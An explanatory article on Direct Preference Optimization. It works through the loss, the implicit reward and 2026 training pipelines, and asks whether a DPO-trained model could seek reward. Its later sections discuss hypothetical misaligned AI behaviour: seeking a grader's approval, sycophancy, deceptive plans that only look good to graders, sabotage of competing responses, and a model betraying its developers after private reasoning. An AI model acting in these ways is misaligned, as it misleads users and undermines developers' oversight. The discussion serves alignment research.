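# Can a Model Trained by Direct Preference Optimization Seek Reward When No Reward Is Computed?

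## How DPO trains a model, and where scores enter

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked better ("chosen") and the other worse ("rejected"). Training makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which was then the usual way to fit a language model to people's preferences. RLHF gives every response a numerical score, called the reward, but standard DPO gives no scores during training. This makes DPO an awkward case for the long-standing worry in AI safety that a model trained with rewards may come to pursue reward itself.

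### Policies, reward models and the usual route

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. This number is usually tiny, so researchers work with its logarithm. A log-probability of −20 means a probability of about two in a billion. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is a *policy*, a rule that gives each possible response to a prompt a probability.

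RLHF usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good example responses. Developers then sample pairs of responses from the fine-tuned model, ask people which response in each pair they prefer, and train a separate network, the *reward model*, to predict those preferences. The reward model gives any response a single number as its score. In the last phase, the policy (the model being trained) writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely.

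A reward model is reliable only on text that resembles its training data, and optimization against its scores, carried far enough, takes the policy out of that range. Developers therefore charge the policy for moving. They keep a frozen copy of the model from before this phase, the *reference policy*, and measure the distance from it by the KL divergence: the average, over responses the policy itself writes, of the logarithm of the policy's probability divided by the reference policy's. The quantity to maximize is then

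average reward − β × KL(policy, reference policy)

where β sets the price of drift. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty also preserves variety in the output, which could otherwise collapse into a single high-reward answer.

The step from comparisons to scores needs a theory of how people choose, and the common one is the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that every response has a hidden reward r, and that the chance of someone preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference:

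P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities, so comparisons can determine only the difference between rewards. Training a reward model means adjusting its scores to make people's choices as probable as possible under this formula.

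### The loss and its gradient

Rafailov and colleagues showed that the policy which best solves the RLHF problem already determines the reward, up to a constant for each prompt. One can therefore put the policy's own probabilities where the reward model's score would go. The stand-in is the *implicit reward*. Writing π for the policy and π_ref for the reference policy, it is

r̂(response) = β × log [π(response) / π_ref(response)]

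It is positive for a response that the policy has made more likely than the reference policy did, and negative for one it has made less likely. Substituted into the Bradley-Terry formula, it yields the DPO loss for one pair:

loss = −log σ(r̂(chosen) − r̂(rejected))

The difference inside the brackets is the *margin*, and training lowers the loss by widening it. The gradient, which gives the direction in parameter space along which the loss rises fastest, is

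gradient = −β × σ(r̂(rejected) − r̂(chosen)) × [∇ log π(chosen) − ∇ log π(rejected)]

and each training step moves the opposite way. The square bracket supplies the direction: parameters that make the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less. The σ factor is a weight between 0 and 1. It stands at one half when training begins, because policy and reference policy are then identical and every margin is zero. It approaches 1 for pairs that the implicit reward ranks badly wrong and 0 for pairs it already ranks right by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weight the model can degenerate.

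β appears both outside, as a multiplier, and inside the two implicit rewards, and its effects there pull against each other. Outside, a larger β means a larger step. Inside, it makes the margin grow faster for the same change in probability, so the weight dies away sooner and the policy settles nearer to where it started. The inner effect wins in the long run. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, of a course on RLHF, puts the upshot simply: a large β keeps the policy close to the reference, and a small one leaves it free to move and to over-optimize.

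Take one pair, with β = 0.1:

| | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, reference policy | −20 | −18 |
| Log-probability, policy | −19 | −21 |
| Change | +1 | −3 |
| Implicit reward | 0.1 | −0.3 |

The margin is 0.1 − (−0.3) = 0.4. Since σ(0.4) is about 0.60, the loss is −log 0.60, or about 0.51, down from 0.69 at the start. The gradient weight is σ(−0.4), or about 0.40, which is four-fifths of its initial value. The weight is still this high even though the reference policy made the rejected response about seven times as likely as the chosen one and the policy has reversed those odds. With β = 1, the same log-probabilities would give a margin of 4 and a weight of about 0.02, and training on this pair would be nearly complete.

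Most of the margin comes from the rejected response becoming less likely. The loss depends only on the margin, so it would be the same for a policy with log-probabilities of −22 and −24, which has the same margin but makes both responses less likely than before.

The label is the only outside information about quality in this calculation. If "chosen" and "rejected" were swapped, the same four log-probabilities would give a margin of −0.4 and a loss of 0.91. The original implementation, reproduced in Lambert's *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, does have variables named for the chosen and rejected "rewards". These hold the implicit rewards, 0.1 and −0.3 in this example, which measure how far the policy has moved on each response. No grader supplies them, and the code excludes them from the gradient calculation.

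### Reward-seeking and inner alignment

A *reward-seeker* is a model whose behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards, where the grader is whoever or whatever decides which response is better. Suppose graders have tended to favor flattering replies. One model picks up flattery as a habit and flatters everybody. A reward-seeker flatters because it believes the grader likes flattery, and it would stop if it learned that the current grader penalizes it. The two could write identical replies throughout training and differ only when their beliefs about the grader changed. Reward-seeking is easy to picture under reinforcement learning, where every response gets a score that determines the update. (Even there, the model does not ordinarily read the score, which is used to adjust its parameters from outside.) It is harder to picture in a model that has learned only from a fixed file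 of other models' answers.

*Inner alignment* concerns whether a trained model's goals match the standard it was trained on, which is a separate question from whether that standard was good. A developer could train for honest answers with perfect labels and still get a model that aims at something that merely accompanied honesty in the data, such as a careful tone. A model that aims at the grader's approval would be another such failure. In DPO, the standard is comparative, since each label records which of two responses was preferred but not how good either was.

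### What "no reward is computed" can mean

"No reward is computed" can mean that no score from a grader enters the update, that no reward model or other automatic judge took part anywhere in the pipeline, or that no one judged the model's own responses. Standard DPO guarantees only the first. Whether the other two are true depends on where the preference pairs come from.

In some variants of DPO, a score does reach the update, and it sets how strongly the policy should come to favor one response. Lambert points out that standard DPO treats narrow and large wins alike because the label doesn't record the size of the preference. *Ministral 3* (2026), on a family of small open models from the French company Mistral, describes a method that uses this information. The current policy writes two responses, a pairwise reward model estimates the probability that each is the better one, and the loss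 weights both possible orderings by those probabilities. *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) describes the same method and gives the example of a reward model that is only 55% confident. At that confidence, the plain form of such a loss is lowest at a margin of about 0.2 and rises if the margin widens further. With only a "chosen" label, the loss keeps falling as the margin widens.

DPO pipelines use automatic judges to label pairs much more often than they put scores in the loss. This was true of some of the first DPO experiments. Rafailov and colleagues used human labels for dialogue, but used a sentiment classifier to choose the preferred response in a test on film reviews. Lambert writes that most DPO today uses labels from a strong language model. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models from the Swiss AI Initiative, describes the full procedure.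 A pool of 24 models answered the prompts, and Qwen3-235B, a large open model, rated each answer from one to five for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following. For each prompt, the answer with the highest average became "chosen" and the one with the lowest became "rejected", which produced about 246,000 pairs. The DPO loss then used only these labels. The ratings therefore determined which responses the model learned from and in which direction, but not the size of the step.

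Some pairs are made without a judge. For the reasoning model in *Olmo 3*, a fully open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) used Qwen3 32B to write every chosen response and the far weaker Qwen3 0.6B to write every rejected one. Nobody compared the two. Training Olmo 3 to imitate more of the stronger model's answers had made it worse, but training it on the contrast with the weaker model's answers improved it. It is hard to say who the grader would be in such data, because the label shows which model wrote each response and matches quality only on average. The chat version of Olmo 3 mixes methods. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) lists 125,000 pairs made by this strong-over-weak rule, 125,000 that a GPT model judged, and 10,000 multi-turn conversations.

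For reward-seeking, the most important distinction is probably whether the model's own responses are judged. Olmo 3 wrote none of the responses in its reasoning pairs. In *WildReward* (2026), by contrast, the model wrote four responses to each prompt before its DPO training, a reward model scored them, and the best and worst became a pair. *Online* DPO repeats this process throughout training. For the 8-billion-parameter Apertus model, the current version of the model wrote 12 responses to each prompt, a judge scored their helpfulness, the best and worst became a pair, and the model was updated before the next batch. Apart from the form of the update, this is the same loop as in RLHF, where the model writes responses, a grader scores them, and the next version writes more of what scored well.

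A comparison in the same report suggests that the loop makes a practical difference. Starting from the same supervised checkpoint, offline DPO barely changed the score on IFEval, a test of following checkable instructions (80.2 before, 80.0 after), while online DPO raised it to 86.1. Reinforcement learning with automatic constraint checkers reached 85.8. The offline pairs came from a different judge as well as different writers, so the difference in writers may not explain the whole gap.

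These recipes combine the possibilities differently:

| Recipe | Score in the update? | What decides the label | Who wrote the responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues, dialogue | No | Human choice | An unidentified language model |
| Ettinger and colleagues, reasoning model | No | Which model wrote it | Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B |
| *Apertus 1.5*, offline | No | Language-model judge | A pool of 24 models |
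| *WildReward*, offline | No | Reward model | The model itself, before training |
| *Apertus 1.5*, online | No | Language-model judge | The model itself, during training |
| *Ministral 3* | Yes | Pairwise reward model | The model itself, during training |

### DPO beside reinforcement learning in 2026

DPO is still in regular use, mostly as one of several training stages. In Olmo 3, it comes between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with *verifiable rewards*, where a program checks the answer. Ettinger and colleagues tested these stages on the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, with a single run of each combination. The average benchmark score was 70.1 after supervised training alone, 72.7 with DPO added, 71.9 with reinforcement learning added instead, and 74.1 with both. In Apertus 1.5 and the reasoning versions of Ministral 3, DPO comes after reinforcement learning. The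 chat versions of Ministral 3 go straight from supervised training to online DPO.

NVIDIA alone has used several training methods for its Nemotron models. *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) describes a preference stage whose loss includes DPO and whose labels come from correct answers, followed by four rounds of reinforcement learning. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) lists reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and then a separate RLHF stage. NVIDIA added distillation from several specialized teacher models for the larger *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026) describes a chat teacher trained mainly by RLHF, using a reward model that compares each response with a fixed answer from another company's model.

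Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, thinks DPO can produce a solid model but not the best one, and suspects that most large laboratories have the engineering staff to use methods that could produce better models. Access for outside customers varies by provider. Microsoft (2026) published a guide to DPO on its Foundry platform in February. According to OpenAI's *Direct preference optimization* guide, the company is winding down its fine-tuning service, and eligible existing customers can create new training jobs until January 6, 2027.

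With these mixed pipelines, researchers cannot tell from the finished model whether DPO or reinforcement learning produced a given disposition, such as reward-seeking. Olmo 3 is a partial exception. Its developers released the checkpoint from the end of each stage, so researchers can test the model after DPO and before any reinforcement learning.

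## What the algebra says about the implicit reward

The implicit reward comes from solving the RLHF objective exactly and working backwards from the solution. In a sense, a DPO-trained policy maximizes its implicit reward, but every language model does so in the same sense, including those never trained on preferences. This is therefore weak support for the argument that a DPO model is a reward maximizer whether or not anyone ever computed a score.

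### From the reward to the policy and back

Fix one prompt, and let r(y) be the reward of response y. The RLHF objective is then

average of r(y) under π − β × KL(π, π_ref)

The solution multiplies the reference policy's probability for each response by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here Z, the *partition function*, is the sum of π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all possible responses. Its only job is to make the probabilities add up to one. To check that π* really is the best policy, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

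r(y) = β log [π*(y) / π_ref(y)] + β log Z

Now put this expression into the objective. The penalty is the average of β log [π(y) / π_ref(y)], so the reference policy cancels, leaving

β log Z − β × KL(π, π*)

Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The objective is therefore highest when π equals π*.

The formula for r(y) is the step DPO depends on, and it contains one awkward term. Z is a sum over every response the model could write, which is far too many to compute. But Z is the same for all responses to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences:

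r(A) − r(B) = β log [π*(A) / π_ref(A)] − β log [π*(B) / π_ref(B)]

The DPO loss comes from replacing π* with the policy being trained and choosing that policy's parameters to maximize the probability of the observed labels.

Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions *equivalent* if the difference between them depends only on the prompt. For example, adding 5 to the reward of every response to one prompt and subtracting 2 from the reward of every response to another gives an equivalent reward function. Equivalent rewards predict the same preferences, since the added constant cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. They also have the same optimal policy, since adding the constant multiplies the policy's numerator and its denominator, Z, by the same factor.

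Theorem 1 of the DPO paper states that, under mild assumptions, every class of equivalent rewards contains one of the form β log [π(y) / π_ref(y)] for some policy π. The proof takes any reward in the class and subtracts β log Z. That term depends only on the prompt, so the result is still in the class, and the formula above shows that it has the required form. It is the only reward in the class for which Z equals 1. DPO can therefore represent any preferences that a separate Bradley-Terry reward model could. Like that model, though, it learns nothing from the labels about how good a prompt's responses are as a group.

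The theorem is about what the formula can represent, which may differ from what a training run produces. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Reward Bias Substitution* about a version of DPO with a length penalty. The ideal solution for that version is the policy RLHF would reach with the same penalty in the reward, but training on a fixed set of pairs might not reach it.

### Every policy is optimal for its own implicit reward

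The derivation starts with a reward and arrives at a policy. The tempting argument starts with a finished policy, works out its implicit reward, and observes that the policy is the best possible one for that reward. Lamparth and colleagues prove that this works for any policy π that gives no probability to responses the reference policy rules out completely. Language models normally meet this condition because they give every token at least a tiny probability. When the implicit reward r̂ is used as the reward, the optimum formula multiplies π_ref(y) by exp(r̂(y)/β), which is π(y) / π_ref(y). The product is π(y), and these probabilities already add up to one, so the optimum is π itself.

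This proof doesn't depend on preferences, labels or DPO. A model fine-tuned on recipes is also the optimum of its own implicit reward, measured against the model it started from, and so are a model trained to refuse every request and a network with random weights. If "maximizes its implicit reward" described a goal, all of them would have it. The identity isn't evidence against reward-seeking either, because a DPO model that did care about its grader's approval would also satisfy it.

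The average implicit reward under π is β times the average of log [π(y) / π_ref(y)], which is β × KL(π, π_ref) by definition. The penalty is the same number, so the penalized objective is exactly zero for every policy scored by its own implicit reward.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and β = 1:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Policy | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
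| Ratio | 1.40 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Implicit reward | 0.336 | −0.405 | −0.693 |

The average implicit reward is 0.7 × 0.336 − 0.2 × 0.405 − 0.1 × 0.693, or about 0.085. The KL divergence is the same sum, so subtracting it from the average reward leaves zero. If the rewards are fixed at the values in the table, every other policy scores lower. The reference policy scores −0.092. A policy that always answers A has an average reward of 0.336 and a KL penalty of 0.693, for a total of −0.357.

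If the implicit reward is instead recalculated as the policy changes, every policy scores zero, so none is better than another. Without the penalty, the recalculated average equals the policy's distance from the reference policy. It is largest when the policy always gives the response that is least likely under the reference policy. In the example this is C, with a score of 1.61, even if every label marked C as the worst of the three. A model that wanted high implicit reward for itself, and could change its own probabilities, would want to move away from the reference policy regardless of what the labels favored.

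A more sensible maximizer would take the rewards in the table as fixed, ignore the penalty, and always answer A. The policy answers A only 70% of the time and otherwise gives B or C, both of which have negative implicit reward. The difference is sharper with the same reference policy and a policy of (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). The ratios are then 1.2, 0.33 and 1.5, so the maximizer would always answer C, while the policy answers A twice as often as C. Ordinary sampling doesn't use the reference policy. Training requires the frozen copy, but the developer can delete it afterwards without changing how the model writes.

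Imitation can also be described as reward maximization. In *on-policy distillation*, a student model writes responses and learns to match a teacher model's probabilities for them. *Learning beyond Teacher* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows, by adding and subtracting one term, that this is also KL-penalized reinforcement learning with the reward log [teacher / reference]. The reference can be any model, because it cancels.

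Their method becomes something more than copying when they multiply the reward by a weight λ and leave the penalty alone. As *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination* (2026) also derives, the best policy is then proportional to π_ref × (teacher / π_ref)^λ. A weight of 1 gives back the teacher, and a larger weight goes past it. With the policy from the table as the teacher, the results are:

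| Weight on the reward | A | B | C | Average implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (reference policy) | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | −0.09 |
| 1 (the policy itself) | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.842 | 0.115 | 0.043 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.983 | 0.014 | 0.002 | 0.32 |
| No penalty | 1.000 | 0 | 0 | 0.34 |

A DPO policy has weight 1 regardless of what it learned in training. Raising the weight requires a further process that computes the ratio and amplifies it.

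### Reading the probabilities as forecasts

Looking at single tokens makes the reward-maximizing picture seem more natural. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, treat writing as a series of decisions, in which the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token. In reinforcement learning, the *Q-value* of an action is the total future reward to expect after taking it, the *value* V of a situation is what to expect before choosing, and the *advantage* of an action is how much it improves on that. A language model turns raw scores, called logits, into token probabilities. The paper shows that these logits can serve as optimal Q-values, and that for the optimal policy

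β log [π*(token) / π_ref(token)] = r(token) + V(text after it) − V(text before it)

The right-hand side is an advantage. On this reading, the log-ratio for a token measures how much choosing it raises the expected reward of the whole response, and a DPO model would contain a running forecast of reward. An agent that planned for reward would need such a forecast.

There is some evidence that the ratios carry this kind of information. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues took a summary of a Reddit post about a job offer and planted two errors in it, changing the offer from 38,000 to 250,000 and the entry-level position to one in management. They then calculated the log-ratio between the DPO model and its reference policy for every token. The ratios stood out at the wrong salary and the wrong position and were about the same elsewhere, although the training labels had covered only whole summaries.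 The example was chosen by hand, and the appendix has a few more, so it shows that the ratios can locate errors but not how often they do.

As a claim about goals, though, the token-level reading has the same defect as before. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues prove that reward functions and optimal Q-functions match one to one, and conclude that any language model is optimal for some token-level reward. That includes a random network, whose output for each word can be read as a forecast of reward. They also write that DPO "does not train a policy to maximize reward". In their account, training adjusts the reward function, and the policy is always optimal for the current one.

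The labels also determine the forecasts less than the formula suggests. Adding up the log-ratios over a response cancels every intermediate V, because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only the value at the start remains, and since it depends only on the prompt, it cancels in comparisons, as Z did. Labels on whole responses therefore constrain the total but do little to determine how it should be divided among tokens. A total of 0.4 over two tokens could be 0.3 and 0.1, or −1 and 1.4.

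Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*. They trained models with DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to reasoning problems and used the log-ratio as a score. For comparison, they trained the same ratio to predict from each partial solution whether the finished one would be correct. With the 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, the DPO score was slightly worse at picking the best of several complete math solutions (26.3% correct against 28.1%) and much worse on ProcessBench, a test of finding the faulty step in a solution (F1 scores of 27.8 against 39.1). The ProcessBench solutions were also in an unfamiliar format, which probably accounts for some of the difference, and with the 8-billion-parameter version the gap shrank to 42.4 against 45.6. Still, a DPO model's ratio seems to work better for scoring finished answers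 than for predicting from a partial answer whether the finished one will be correct.

### When something computes the ratio

A defender of the reward-maximizing view can accept all of this and correctly reply that the identity is empty only as long as nobody uses the implicit reward. Once a program computes that reward and acts on the result, a high ratio is a real target. Several systems do this. Whether the model itself is seeking reward in such a system depends on which part of the system does the maximizing.

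*Beam search* keeps several partial responses and extends the most promising ones. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues applied it to DPO-trained summarizers with 2.8 billion parameters, and had GPT-4 compare their summaries with ones that people had preferred. Keeping five candidates improved win rates by 10–15% over keeping one. With more than five, the summaries became extremely long and the win rate fell, even though GPT-4 is known to favor length. The researchers see this as over-optimization of a learned reward, which one would expect if the search had a real target.

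However, the search was for the response with the highest probability under the policy, which is not always the one with the highest implicit reward. In their derivation, this is equivalent to searching for the highest reward plus β log π_ref, a term that favors responses that were likely under the reference policy and cancels the reference from the ratio. For the policy (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) above, searching for the highest probability returns A, while searching for the highest ratio returns C.

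In *Weak-to-Strong Search*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) built a system that does search for responses with a high ratio. A large frozen model proposes several continuations of a few tokens each. The program scores each candidate by the difference between the log-probabilities that a small tuned model and its untuned version assign to it. It keeps the best-scoring candidates, repeats the process, and returns the response with the highest score. With zephyr-7b-beta, a DPO-trained model, as the tuned model, this raised the win rate of Llama-3-70B-Instruct against GPT-4 Turbo from 34.4% to 37.9%, and that of GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct from 16.0% to 20.1%. On their own, the small models win only about 10% of such comparisons. Because the large model writes all the candidates, the search stays close to text that model would plausibly produce. Zhou and colleagues warn that a more aggressive search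 may over-optimize.

The whole system has a target in this case, and a specific line of code contains it. But the small DPO model only supplies probabilities, as it would for any query. Its weights are the same with or without the search program, so even if the program makes the system maximize the ratio, that doesn't show that the model was already maximizing it.

Reinforcement learning on a log-ratio, by contrast, changes a model's weights. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) used the log-ratio between a 1.5-billion-parameter model after reinforcement learning on math and the same model before it as a reward for training other models. On the AIME 2024 competition problems, Qwen3-1.7B improved from 48.3% to 58.3%. A 7-billion-parameter model that was already better than the small teacher improved from 56.7% to 63.1%, whereas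 training it to imitate the teacher lowered its score to about 50%. So the log-ratio can pass useful information to another model without passing on the teacher's limitations.

This reward is awkward to work with because it has no fixed unit. The ratio equals the teacher's original reward divided by the β used in the teacher's training, up to a constant for each prompt, and neither number can be recovered from the two checkpoints. Feng and colleagues therefore adjust the strength of the penalty during training. According to *D²-OPD* (2026), the student's final distance from the teacher depends on the scale of the ratio as well as the chosen weight. A single large weight can also amplify extreme values of the ratio, which *REOPD* (2026) tries to correct.

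The gains are less reliable when the ratio comes from DPO. Gao and colleagues added a DPO-trained model's token-level ratios to a reward for correct final answers and compared the result with training on correct answers alone. The average score on five math benchmarks rose for two of the four models they tried (from 33.5 to 34.3 for the largest) and fell for the other two (from 9.8 to 8.8 in the worse case). In all these experiments, one model supplies the ratio and another learns from it. The learner's own responses are scored, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, so it has whatever risk of reward-seeking that training carries.

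*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses a DPO model's implicit reward to score the model's own responses. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses become a pair for another round of DPO, with no outside judge. The researchers point out that the current policy is already the optimum for reinforcement learning on this reward with the original reference policy, so there would be nothing to learn. Their method therefore makes the current policy the new reference in each round. If the labels followed the Bradley-Terry probabilities exactly and β stayed the same, the first round would take the three-response policy from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.842, 0.115, 0.043), the row for weight 2 in the table above. The actual method only approximates this, because it always marks the top-scoring response as the winner and mixes in pairs from the original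 training data.

The method worked, with a correction for length. Chen and colleagues report that length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of instruction following, rose by 8.02 percentage points for a model based on Zephyr and 9.35 for one based on Llama 3. Without the correction, the responses that the implicit reward picked as winners were on average 1,031 characters longer than the losers, so the researchers subtracted a length penalty to bring the difference close to zero. The ratio is a real grader here, with its own bias, and its scores for the model's responses determine what the next version learns. A model in that loop could come to aim for high scores, as it could with any other grader. But the new rounds of training would have taught it that aim. The starting policy's optimality for its own implicit reward gives no reason to think that it had the aim before.

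## What such a model could be seeking

The implicit reward makes a poor goal, because a model could raise it by drifting away from the reference policy in any direction. It is easier to imagine a model trying to win the grader's approval, strengthen its own habits, or be included in the product that the developer ships. A model might also seek none of these and have only learned the features that chosen responses tend to share. These possibilities predict different behavior, and DPO can favor some of them much more easily than others.

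### The candidates and what each predicts

Suppose graders compared pairs of answers to medical questions and usually preferred the one with a list of references. After DPO on these pairs, the model adds references to nearly every answer. This behavior alone doesn't show what the model is seeking, if anything.

If a model that seeks the grader's verdict learns that the current grader dislikes references, it will drop them, while a model that has only learned to include references will keep doing so. A model that seeks reinforcement wants training to strengthen whatever produced its response, so it will act just like the verdict-seeker as long as verdicts drive training. If developers announce that they will record a verdict but not train on it, only the verdict-seeker still has a reason to please the grader. A model that seeks deployment will give up a good verdict if getting it would lead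 the developers to withdraw the model.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes an experiment, called an honest test, that could expose some of these differences. Developers truthfully offer a model full control over its weights and training process inside an isolated container, and see whether it sets its own reward to the maximum. A model that cares only about current reward should accept, even if it knows that the developers may then not deploy it, while a model that wants influence after training should decline. The test works only if the model believes the offer, but it may suspect that the developers will interrupt it and train against what it did. Developers would have to offer a DPO model something other than a reward setting, such as control over which response in each pair is labeled "chosen".

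Redwood Research also lists "zero-sum" reward-seekers, which seek a high reward relative to other responses to the same prompt. Some reinforcement learning algorithms score a group of responses against one another, so sabotaging the others would raise a response's reward. DPO's labels are also relative, because a mediocre response is labeled "chosen" if the other one is worse. But a model training on a fixed file can't sabotage the responses in it, because they are already written. Even in online DPO, sabotage would require some way for one response to affect another.

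| What the model seeks | Behavior that would set it apart | How offline DPO could favor it |
|---|---|---|
| A high log-ratio | Drifts toward text the reference policy found unlikely, whatever the labels favored | Only if chosen responses tended to be the unlikely ones |
| The grader's verdict | Changes its style on news about the grader's taste | If knowing the grader's taste helps to tell chosen from rejected |
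| Reinforcement of its own responses | Loses interest in a verdict that nobody will train on | Hardly at all, since its own responses get no labels |
| Deployment | Gives up a good verdict to avoid withdrawal | Not through labels, but perhaps through the developer's choice among finished models |
| Nothing beyond features that tend to win | Keeps its style when the grader's taste changes | Directly |

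### How a feature spreads without a motive

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* gives an explanation of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, that doesn't assume the model wants approval. In its analysis, whether preference training makes a model more or less sycophantic depends on the covariance, measured before that training, between agreeing with the user's stated belief and the learned reward. To a first approximation, sycophancy increases if agreeing responses have a higher average reward than other responses, and decreases if they have a lower one.

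One can see why from the ideal policy π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z. Let p be the share of the reference policy's responses that agree with the user. As 1/β rises from zero, so that the reward begins to count, the share of agreeing responses starts to change at the rate

p(1 − p) × [average reward when agreeing − average reward when not]

With p = 0.4 and a gap of 0.5, the rate is 0.12, so agreement should rise from 40% to about 52% at β = 1. The exact figure is 52.4% if all agreeing responses have one reward and all the others have another. The calculation doesn't involve the model's beliefs, so it would be the same for a model with no idea that graders exist.

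*Four LLM loss functions four flavors of LLM misalignment* (2026) treats sycophancy as the typical fault of both RLHF and DPO, because in both a person picks the response they prefer. It explicitly classifies behavior and leaves aside any deeper motives. That caution seems right, because the covariance alone would lead us to expect a sycophantic DPO model, so its sycophancy is very weak evidence that it seeks approval.

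### Whether reward becomes a goal

An older dispute concerns whether even reinforcement learning produces models that seek reward. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question with several answers on the forum LessWrong, discusses a disagreement between the alignment researcher Alex Turner and the writer Gwern.

Turner's argument concerns *policy-gradient* algorithms, the kind that most RLHF uses. In these algorithms, reward multiplies the update, so it determines how strongly training reinforces the computations that led to an action. For example, a trainer might press a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin. The robot is attending to trash and bins when the reward comes, so training strengthens its tendency to notice trash, pick it up and put it away. Later the robot learns that the button causes the reinforcement. Turner sees no reason why it would then seize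 the button, since nothing in its history has strengthened a desire for reinforcement.

Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce a model that aims at reward, because training selects just as hard for everything that goes along with reward, such as a clean floor. Similarly, evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but most humans have other aims. Turner reserves the term "reward optimizer" for an agent that would reliably choose reward over a completed task if it could have only one.

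One step of this argument is weaker for language models. The robot had no concept of reward when its training began, but a language model learns about reinforcement learning and reward-seeking AI systems from text before any preference training. Thoughts about reward can therefore occur early enough for training to strengthen them. Turner accepts this and considers reward optimization more likely than he once did, though he still doesn't expect ordinary reinforcement learning to produce it on its own.

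Gwern's counterexamples are systems that plan. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, searches through future moves and uses a neural network to evaluate the resulting positions. As the search goes deeper, actual wins and losses replace the network's estimates. If capturing a piece would lose the game, a deep enough search finds this out and the program doesn't capture it, no matter how often captures accompanied wins in the past. Gwern argues that such a system optimizes its reward and uses the network to save computation. Turner answers that the network plays very well without search, so much of the program's skill comes from learned evaluations rather than direct pursuit of the win signal.

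One of the answers in *When is reward ever the optimization target* extends Gwern's side to algorithms that contain no planner. If only the left of two levers gives reward, a simple network with no input, trained by policy gradient, learns to pull left. If the reward then moves to the right lever, the network keeps pulling left until further training slowly changes its behavior. A recurrent network, which has a memory, can instead be trained on the same task with its reward history as input and with the rewarded lever switched now and then. After a switch, this network pulls the wrong lever perhaps five times, gets no reward, and changes to the other one, even though its weights are frozen throughout. The training algorithm had no model of the environment, but it produced a network that tracks where the reward is and pursues it.

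People in this debate distinguish three phrases. A system is *optimized for* X if training shaped it according to X, *optimal for* X if no alternative would score higher on X, and *optimizing for* X if it chooses its actions by their effect on X. The simple network was optimized for reward, and was optimal for it until the payout moved, but was never optimizing for it. A DPO model is optimized for a wide margin on its training pairs and, like every policy, is optimal for its own implicit reward minus the KL penalty. Neither fact implies that it is optimizing for anything.

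The lever example also indicates what DPO would need to produce a reward-seeker in the same way. The recurrent network learned to follow reward because its input contained evidence about where the reward was and because that location kept changing. A typical preference file has no record of earlier verdicts and reflects roughly one set of tastes, so a model with a fixed habit would fit it as well as one that attends to the grader. If the prompts carry information about the grader, however, a model could learn to use it.

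### Looking good to a grader

There is an argument that DPO can teach deception but is unlikely to teach hidden power-seeking. It starts from how people label pairs. When a model's response is a plan, say for making money, the grader doesn't carry out both plans and compare bank balances. The grader reads them and picks the one that seems better. Training therefore favors responses according to

average, over graders and prompts, of how good the grader expects the results to be

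and the actual results don't appear. A bad plan that looks good can win, so the method does encourage misleading responses. But the deception has to last only until the grader chooses. A plan for gaining power would have to be complicated, and a model is very unlikely to find a complicated strategy without encouragement along the way. Graders who recognized the intermediate steps wouldn't prefer them, and graders who couldn't follow them would have no particular reason to.

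Steven Byrnes reached a similar conclusion about *process-based supervision*, in which people judge whether an AI's steps seem sensible instead of rewarding the outcome. But in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* he argued that the conclusion depends on what the model does before it responds. A model has little room for hidden strategy if it thinks briefly and prints some text, but a great deal if it reasons privately for six hours with a large scratchpad and a copy of the internet. It might then succeed the first time it tried to betray its developers, using an action unlike any that graders had compared, so an average of their past verdicts would give no information about it.

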